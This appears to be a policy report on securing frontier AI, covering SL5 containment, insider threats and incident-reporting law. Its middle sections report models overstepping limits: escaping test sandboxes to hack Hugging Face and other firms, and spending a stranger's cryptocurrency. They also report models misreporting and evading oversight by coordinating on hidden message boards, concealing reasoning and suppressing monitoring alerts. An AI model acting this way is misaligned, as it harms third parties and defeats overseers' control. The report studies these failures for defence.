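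Hackers also got into the office IT systems of the NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant*. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* dates the intrusion to August rather than July, and says the hackers may have been Chinese state actors or Russian criminals. The attack did not directly affect the plant's production machinery, which is "likely" air-gapped, according to The National CIO Review's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*.

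The classified networks seem not to have been breached, although the evidence is thin. One unnamed person told reporters that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised (Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025)). When suspected Russian hackers got into the NNSA in 2020, a source likewise told Fortune (2020) that they had affected unclassified systems. We would expect both outcomes if the air gap works, but we would see the same if a more careful spy had crossed it unnoticed.

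A SharePoint server on a classified network may well have had the same flaws, but hackers on the internet could not have reached it directly. Microsoft's cloud customers were safer than organisations that ran their own servers, so owning the servers was no protection by itself. This should concern a university or agency that wants to keep a model on its own machines, because it would also have to keep up with security patches. Staff tend to keep plans and research notes in SharePoint, so an AI company that divided its networks in the same way might have had its methods stolen even though its model weights stayed safe.

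### The SL5 standard

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public plan for bringing this kind of protection to AI companies. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to move to SL5, the top of RAND's scale, within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to the draft, but no company has to follow it. The group is building mock SL5 data centres with AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

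The draft adds to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers only the items that hosts must plan years ahead, grouped into ten families.

| Family | Example of what the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two people authorise any operation on the weights |
| Configuration management | Only tested and signed code runs next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
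| Physical protection | At least two authorised people are present in secure areas |
| Programme management | One team combines security, legal and personnel staff to look for insider threats |
| Personnel security | Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels |
| Acquisition | Contracts specify a chip's security features before its design is final |
| Supply chain | Inspectors check hardware for tampering and counterfeits |
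| Communications protection | An air gap surrounds the network, and hardware caps outgoing data |
| Information integrity | Chips reject unsigned code, and the host screens incoming data for hidden attacks |

The air-gapped network would hold everything a company needs to train models, do research and use the models internally. Within it, the weights would be kept in smaller "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Staff elsewhere on the network could query the models in an enclave, but hardware would limit how fast data could leave it.

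This works for a model that helps with research but not for one that serves the public. At a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take about 230 days. The same cap would let 500 copies of the model work for the company's researchers, if each copy writes 50 fragments of text a second at 4 bytes a fragment. Serving a million customers at once would take 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the weights in under three hours. So a company that sold access to the same model would need another copy outside the enclave, with weaker protection. The task force is mainly concerned with automated AI research, and expects the best models to earn more of their value from that research than from customers.

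The cap also makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other over a network, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. The draft suggests that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but says the rule may make training across sites infeasible.

Incoming data is a harder problem. Models need huge amounts of text and code from outside, and an attacker can plant material in that data that corrupts a model during training or hijacks it later. The draft requires hosts to quarantine and screen all of it, and to have people review what the screening flags. According to the draft, even the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

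### Chips, shielding and staff

No host can buy the hardware the draft describes off the shelf. An AI chip would have to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controlled the computer around it or had physical possession of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Designers have to add such features before manufacturing starts, so a company that wants them in 2029 should already be negotiating with its suppliers.

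A partial substitute is to make the weights unusable on unapproved machines. The security firm OPAQUE published an open standard for this in September 2026, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The draft also calls for shielded cabinets around the computers in an enclave. They would weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This is partly a precaution against the model, which might learn to send messages by varying the signals its hardware gives off.

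People would need the highest of the five sensitivity levels to enter a secure area unescorted. A company would vet them with its own version of the government's questionnaire, which, according to the draft, is probably not enough against a major power. The company's security chief would also certify the building. The draft questions whether such self-certification means much, and what happened at Y-12 is a reason for scepticism.

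### What the precautions cost in research time

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much SL5 would slow research down. RAND's July 2026 study of how to protect methods, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, describes the burden qualitatively, as minimal at the two lowest levels, noticeable at the third, and likely to change how the whole organisation works at the top two. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the highest levels would be expensive, but disagreed on whether the protection was worth it.

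How much the enclaves slow research probably depends a good deal on how long the host takes to approve new code. The draft bans interactive programming inside the enclaves, so researchers could not fix code there as they go. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher needs 12 attempts of 10 minutes each to get a program working, which takes two hours. If every attempt also has to wait an hour for testing and signing, the work takes 14 hours. If a tenth of the company's research has to happen in an enclave and slows down this much, the whole programme takes 60% longer. With a five-minute wait, it takes 5% longer.

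The other nine-tenths could continue under looser rules, because the draft lets AI models write and run unreviewed experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves. But researchers who study a model's internal workings need access to its weights, so some safety research would face the longest waits.

### Why buildings protect weights better than ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an AI company's methods, grouped into nine categories. Most of them can also be used to steal model weights. The categories and numbers in this table come from RAND, and the last column is a rough judgement.

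| Category | Routes | How much a secure building and an air gap help |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | A lot against attackers on the internet |
| Stealing or extending logins | 3 | A lot, since a password is useless from outside |
| Breaking the access system | 2 | A lot, for the same reason |
| Going around the access system | 2 | Only if nobody keeps a copy elsewhere |
| Attacks that use AI systems | 5 | Somewhat, but poisoned data can still get in |
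| Recruiting or manipulating people | 7 | Very little |
| Surveillance and attacks on networks | 9 | A lot, but only inside the building |
| Physical access | 9 | A lot, but only inside the building |
| Suppliers | 4 | Little, because the building is full of bought equipment |

A host can keep a model's weights inside a secure building at all times, but it can't do the same with methods, because researchers still know them when they go home. From SL2 upwards, RAND's weight-security scale requires hosts to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops.

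To contain methods, a host has to restrict its staff's lives as well as its computers. At the fourth of RAND's five levels for methods, staff could work remotely only from approved places, and the host would review their social media posts. At the fifth level, they could not work remotely on the protected methods, their travel would be limited, and the site might include living quarters.

Scientists at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory lived behind a fence and censors read their mail, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

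RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no single person can give away all of it. Separate rooms and networks help, but AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects. The experts disagreed about soundproofing and shielding. Those from intelligence work mostly thought them essential against a foreign state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

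The SL5 draft lets a host adopt fewer of the SCIF rules if it is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys. A company that took this option might leave its meeting rooms much as they are. The recorder that OpenAI found in September was in a meeting room.

### What each host could build

Universities are furthest from having this kind of security. Their researchers share computing clusters, which are also small by industry standards. Princeton's purchase of 300 leading Nvidia chips was notable for a university in 2024. Some universities run classified laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, usually on separate sites. But a group that keeps a small hazardous model on a separate machine can simply take the machine offline and lock the room.

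Companies have the chips, but they designed their data centres to keep the chips busy and serve customers quickly. Adding gapless walls and shielding to a finished building is difficult, so a company would probably do better to build a new site for its most dangerous models, though it may not spend the money. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Official standards for such sites are still in preparation. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework.

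Agencies have secure rooms, guards and separate networks, but much less computing power than the biggest AI companies. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore uses for classified weapons work, has about 44,000 AI-capable processors, while xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at a single site in 2025. Agencies have been turning to companies for more computing power. In June, NNSA opened a cloud service with Amazon for secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA, 2026). A month later, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

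Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an agency could probably run a copy of a frontier model in a classified facility sooner than a company could build an SL5 site. But the agency would struggle to train the next model in that facility.

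## When the model itself crosses the boundary

Fences and air gaps exist mainly to keep thieves out, but containment can also fail without a thief or a disloyal employee. In 2026 several AI companies found that models they were running had reached computers and data outside their permitted environment. The most serious cases began in safety tests. Before releasing a model, companies measure how well it can hack, and they usually switch off its safeguards to find out the most it can do.

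### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had found an intruder in its systems earlier that week and that the intruder was an autonomous AI. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day.

The models had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, played a smaller part. OpenAI was running many copies at once as agents, each working through a long task on its own with software tools. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install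 software through an internet-connected service on OpenAI's network. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get online. They also used the service as a message board to share discoveries, although they were supposed to work separately.

The agents then searched other companies' systems for answers to the exercises. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The full numbers may be higher, because OpenAI asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical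 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The attack didn't raise the agents' scores. Most agents already had the hidden codes, but some had read the published grading rules, which also require the solver to use the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't require this. The exercises were part of the problem, because agents that couldn't succeed honestly rarely gave up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

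OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The first message dates from May 12, and an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The agents' activity crashed the software service on July 4, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Their staff restarted the tests, and agents were back online by July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. From July 13 they attacked OpenAI's network and eventually took full control of a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 finally led the company to investigate.

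OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring of such behaviour. But it suggests that executives should have listened to the two employees who had reportedly warned them about poor monitoring during tests.

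### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases within two days, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

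All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, which also ask a model to break into a computer and find a hidden code. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so none of the models had to break out.

| Model | What it did during the exercise | What it reached |
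|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Login details and several hundred rows of real data, some of which it deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public site | 15 systems that installed the package, then a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | One company's web application |
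| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Carried on after it was unable to abort its task | Other organisations' systems |

Anthropic told the first three organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had noticed nothing.

In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but it has since changed its mind. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated, and Anthropic at first took this at face value. Researchers then re-ran the model from various points in the record and made it clearer to it that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and mostly attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as reckless and its reasoning as biased towards finishing the task. The internal research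 model originally stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

How hosts compare depends a good deal on which explanation is right. A host with more careful network staff could avoid the configuration mistake, but a reckless model would behave recklessly at any host.

### Three companies and one testing firm

Meta's case became public in early August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet during another of Irregular's exercises and broke into a company that Meta has not named. Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. The article also cites a report that the model altered the victim's internal systems. In its first statement, Meta blamed a "misconfiguration", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's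 *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta when it had first detected the activity and whether anyone had been watching the test (Blunt Rochester, 2026).

OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared a name with the exercise's fictional company. Mistakes at one contractor affected three competing companies, and could easily have affected a university or agency that had hired the same firm.

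### Failures outside the hacking tests

OpenAI's other cases did less damage, but several began with ordinary office work, which makes those more relevant to a host that wants models to do research or handle documents.

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

| Task or setting | What the models did |
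|---|---|
| Summarising its own earlier work (an unreleased relative of Astra, the model that OpenAI had launched on September 3) | Wrote instructions to ignore the developer's messages into 27 summaries |
| Training of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data |
| Finding earnings figures | Searched public code for other people's access keys, then made the figures up |
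| Finding citations and matching images | Uploaded data and an image to public sites without asking the user |
| Separate training exercises | Exchanged answers through OpenAI's internal software service |
| Joint work on a spreadsheet | Put the file on a public site, despite instructions to use only local files |

The first two cases involved deception, but the models apparently didn't reach anything outside the boundary. In most of the other four, the model took a forbidden shortcut to finish a routine task. OpenAI itself reported all six.

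Outsiders found some of the other cases. In early September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for programmers, using it to communicate with each other for weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that, according to those researchers, the company seemed to have known about the activity by June.

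OpenAI announced on September 25 that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and took public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI discovered this during its continuing review of its models, and found no sign that the agents had used anyone's account or changed anything. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on a Department of Education website. The hack failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also saw activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several state governments, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

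Reports emerged in October that models asked to look up public data had broken into live systems and taken non-public records (Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*). Another model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and did not mention this in its report.

### Would basic security have been enough?

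The models in these cases could reach the internet because of a mistake, an unknown flaw or a deliberate choice by the host. Nobody was watching closely enough to stop them in time, and they were better at hacking, or more persistent, than the people running them had expected.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because the company lacked sufficient controls and its models improved faster than it expected. Many security experts think the speed of improvement matters less, and that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

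The experts are clearly right about the cases at Irregular. Somebody should have checked that the connection was closed, and Anthropic itself believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the connection had been closed. They are only partly right about Hugging Face, because basic security can't be expected to stop an attack through unknown flaws. But OpenAI also made two mistakes that didn't require an especially clever model. It gave models that it was testing for hacking ability a shared service with an internet connection, and then failed to act on what its own staff saw in May.

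Chen's explanation fits the office tasks better. An agent that looks up company earnings needs the internet, so the host can't disconnect it. Instead, the host has to limit which sites the agent can use and what it can send, and notice when the agent does something no employee would have thought to try. This is harder than disconnecting the agent, and it will probably get harder as models improve.

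### The pause on Astra and its cost

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. The pause included some of the training for Astra, which had no part in the attack.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it would delay Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading company had slowed one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 18 a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. That run restarted on August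 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated the model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI says the new safeguards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but has not given a total. Outside experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the monitors raise a serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false; otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.

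A delay of a few weeks is a real sacrifice for a company that had been reluctant to hold up releases for security, but it is less clear how much safer Astra is. In OpenAI's simulated hacking tests, models could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. That is a big improvement if it holds up outside the tests, but a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would get the same score. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored.

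### A government host with the same models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm.

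AISI had left the internet connection open so agents could download tools. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved. It also had no monitoring designed for the test. The activity began on July 25, and general security software detected unusual data leaving the network on July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

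So the models behaved much the same at AISI as at the companies, and AISI made some of the same mistakes. Once it had an alert, AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI, but it had 122 runs to review, which a small team can read in a few days. AISI is also a civilian research body that publishes its findings, so its experience is weak evidence of how a secret agency operates.

An intelligence agency would probably run its most sensitive models behind an air gap. That would have stopped the attacks on outside companies, but not the one on OpenAI's own research cluster, because the agents were already on that network. On a classified network, agents could still reach the agency's own systems, including files on its spies and operations.

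Agencies also want models for work that requires connecting them to other systems. GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, describes its aim as "integrating advanced, AI‑enabled capabilities into agency operations". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that OpenAI has agreed to put its models on the department's network. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that federal agencies got access to the GPT-5.6 models only weeks after one of those models had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The agencies got the commercial versions, which have safeguards that the test versions lacked. OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100 during ExploitGym. Still, a model that can read an agency's messages and change its files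 could damage much more than one in a test.

### Insider programmes were written for people

Thiergart's advice to treat a capable model as a new kind of insider should suit agencies, which have the most experience guarding against insiders. Some of their methods carry over easily. An agency can give a model access only to the files its task requires, log everything it does and cut off its access when the task ends.

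Other methods depend on the insider being human. Background investigators look for debts, foreign relatives and past crimes, none of which a model has, and the threat of prison does not deter it. The nearest equivalent to a background check is testing before release, but Anthropic says it did not foresee misbehaviour this severe from its own tests.

The two-person rule is also weaker if models give the approvals. It works because two employees rarely betray their employer at the same time, but two copies of one model have had the same training. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because the target was outside its task. Another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A host that uses AI agents to check each other should at least use different models and keep a person in charge of the most dangerous steps.

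A few agents refused to take part and left the message board when they saw what the others were doing, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any of them alerted a person. This is a little like Teixeira's unit, where colleagues saw the problem and did not fully report it, but a developer can train a model to report problems.

Investigators can read the reasoning of an agent that misbehaved and re-run the agent from the moment before it went wrong, a big advantage they did not have with Snowden. But the reasoning can mislead the software that reads it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old cases, those that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too treated the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour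 reliably.

Models can also act faster than human insiders. Insider programmes for people often have weeks or months to notice a pattern. Ding, for example, copied files from Google for about a year. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the same day the company finished blocking it. An agency that reviews its logs once a week would discover such a breach far too late.

### Universities and the thin public record

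Universities have fewer people to do this monitoring. A company can page its security engineers at three in the morning, whereas a doctoral student may start a long test on Friday evening and look at the results on Monday. Universities also have less computing power to spare. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a model needs, a university with 300 chips would have to use 50 of them to monitor the model running on the other 250. Few professors would give up that many chips unless a funder required it.

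A university would also be unlikely to cause an incident on OpenAI's scale, because it could not afford to run 1,200 agents on a frontier model for days. But the trouble at AISI came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, and a university could run one agent. Its researchers need to download software just as AISI's did, so they will be inclined to leave the internet connection open.

There is very little public evidence about how often models cross their boundaries at universities or at intelligence and defence agencies. As with leaks, this lack of evidence doesn't show that these institutions are safer. Companies run far more tests, and a university may not have kept the kind of records in which Anthropic found its cases.

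Hosts that run few tests could also go a long time without seeing a failure. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If that rate applied elsewhere, a laboratory that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of having at least one bad run. At AISI the rate was 10 in 122, so the risk depends heavily on the model and the set-up, and a laboratory that has never looked for failures can't tell which rate is closer to its own.

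## Reporting failures: who must tell whom, and who gains from silence

When a host discovers a failure, other hosts often benefit most from hearing about it. Anthropic, for example, discovered its own models' attacks only after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to look. But the host that reports a failure faces the lawsuits and embarrassment, so each has a reason to wait for another to report first.

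Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing a breach would cost a company $20 million, while hiding it would cost $50 million plus a $1 million fine if somebody found out. Hiding the breach would then be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery were below about 39%. Raising the fine to $100 million would lower that threshold to about 13%.

Some kinds of failure are much more likely to be discovered than others. If a model breaks into another company, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did, but if a spy copies documents, often only the host could notice, and it may not. We should therefore expect to hear about fewer thefts than breakouts, even if the two were equally common.

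### OpenAI's silence in 2023

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company built its models. Executives told employees at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

According to the newspaper, the executives reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first reason fits American law fairly well, since breach laws mostly protect people whose personal data is stolen. The second is weaker because, without the FBI's help, the executives were poorly placed to judge who the hacker worked for, and a private individual can sell what he steals to a government.

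OpenAI disclosed far more in 2026, but often under pressure from outsiders. Hugging Face published its own account of the July attack five days before OpenAI's announcement, and outside researchers revealed the thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and as similar to cases it had already shared. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

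The six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September are better evidence of a change because OpenAI reported them itself. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI also announced on September 30 that it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' activity.

According to Duball, those 100 notices went to organisations whose security controls the models had bypassed or whose websites and services they had harmed. A private notice lets the victim repair the damage, but other hosts learn nothing from it.

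### What California counts as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the state laws that make AI companies report failures. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, and no university is known to have trained one that large. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

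| What happens | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone gets into the weights, changes them or copies them out | Only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage |
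| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

This list leaves out most of what a host has to contain. If a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the company to report it until someone was hurt. The list does not cover the theft of methods at all.

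The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the last row could plausibly apply, and agents that escape a test are not clearly deceiving their developer. A later case fits that row better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even there, a lawyer could dispute whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

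A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies as an incident, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally.

The public will not see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year. Secrecy makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but totals won't help another company avoid the same mistake. After Anthropic's tests at Irregular went wrong, for example, the testing firm's name was the useful warning for its other customers, and anonymised totals would leave it out.

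The largest fine is $1 million per violation. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is less than one day's revenue for any of them. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act for ignoring it.

It is also unclear whose discovery starts the reporting period. Some of OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in late May, but the company's leaders didn't understand the problem until July. If the law had covered such activity and the period had started at the first sighting, OpenAI would have had to report to California by mid-June, roughly three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

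### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It also covers cases in which a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). This removes an excuse for waiting to report until an investigation is complete.

But New York's list of incidents resembles California's, and stolen weights again count only if someone dies or is hurt. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the public can't obtain these reports either. The office that will receive them made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general has since announced a separate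 unit to enforce the act. Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader list of reportable incidents than California's rules. A company that signs the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code treats the theft of model weights as a serious breach even if nobody is hurt, so European regulators could hear about a theft that Californian regulators would not.

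OpenAI signed the code, which weakens its claim that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the categories. Reports under the code go to regulators, not the public.

Congress has not created a comparable duty for AI companies, and the safety commitments they agreed with the White House in September are not binding. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A contract to run a model for an intelligence agency could therefore stop a company from reporting a failure to California.

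### OpenAI's own deadlines

In September OpenAI set itself targets for how quickly to tell the public. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI intends to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve.

These targets are more useful to other hosts than the state laws are, because OpenAI publishes the results and nobody has to be injured first. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify, and it faces no penalty for being late. Complex cases involving outsiders will generally take longer, with no fixed limit, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be one of them. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before the victim has fixed it would help other attackers. OpenAI says it may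 publish a first notice before an investigation ends, which would solve much of the problem if done routinely.

### The subpoenas and the lawsuit

OpenAI's July announcement led to government investigations. Fifteen states demanded that the company preserve evidence, and on August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information. California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena on September 30. Around the same time, the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, was widening an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

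The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times. The law requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, and OpenAI promises in its policy to rate each new model's risk in four areas, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no such ratings for its major releases since May. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law.

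California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or still under investigation.

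Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the alleged violations. The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It has a point, because a company that had investigated and published less would have given Bonta less to quote. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and fuller disclosure would have weakened that charge. Other companies could take the case as a reason either to investigate and publish less or to disclose more.

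American aviation encourages pilots to report their mistakes by protecting those who do. Since 1976 they have been able to report in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A similar system could work for AI, although there are so few frontier developers that readers would often guess which one made a report.

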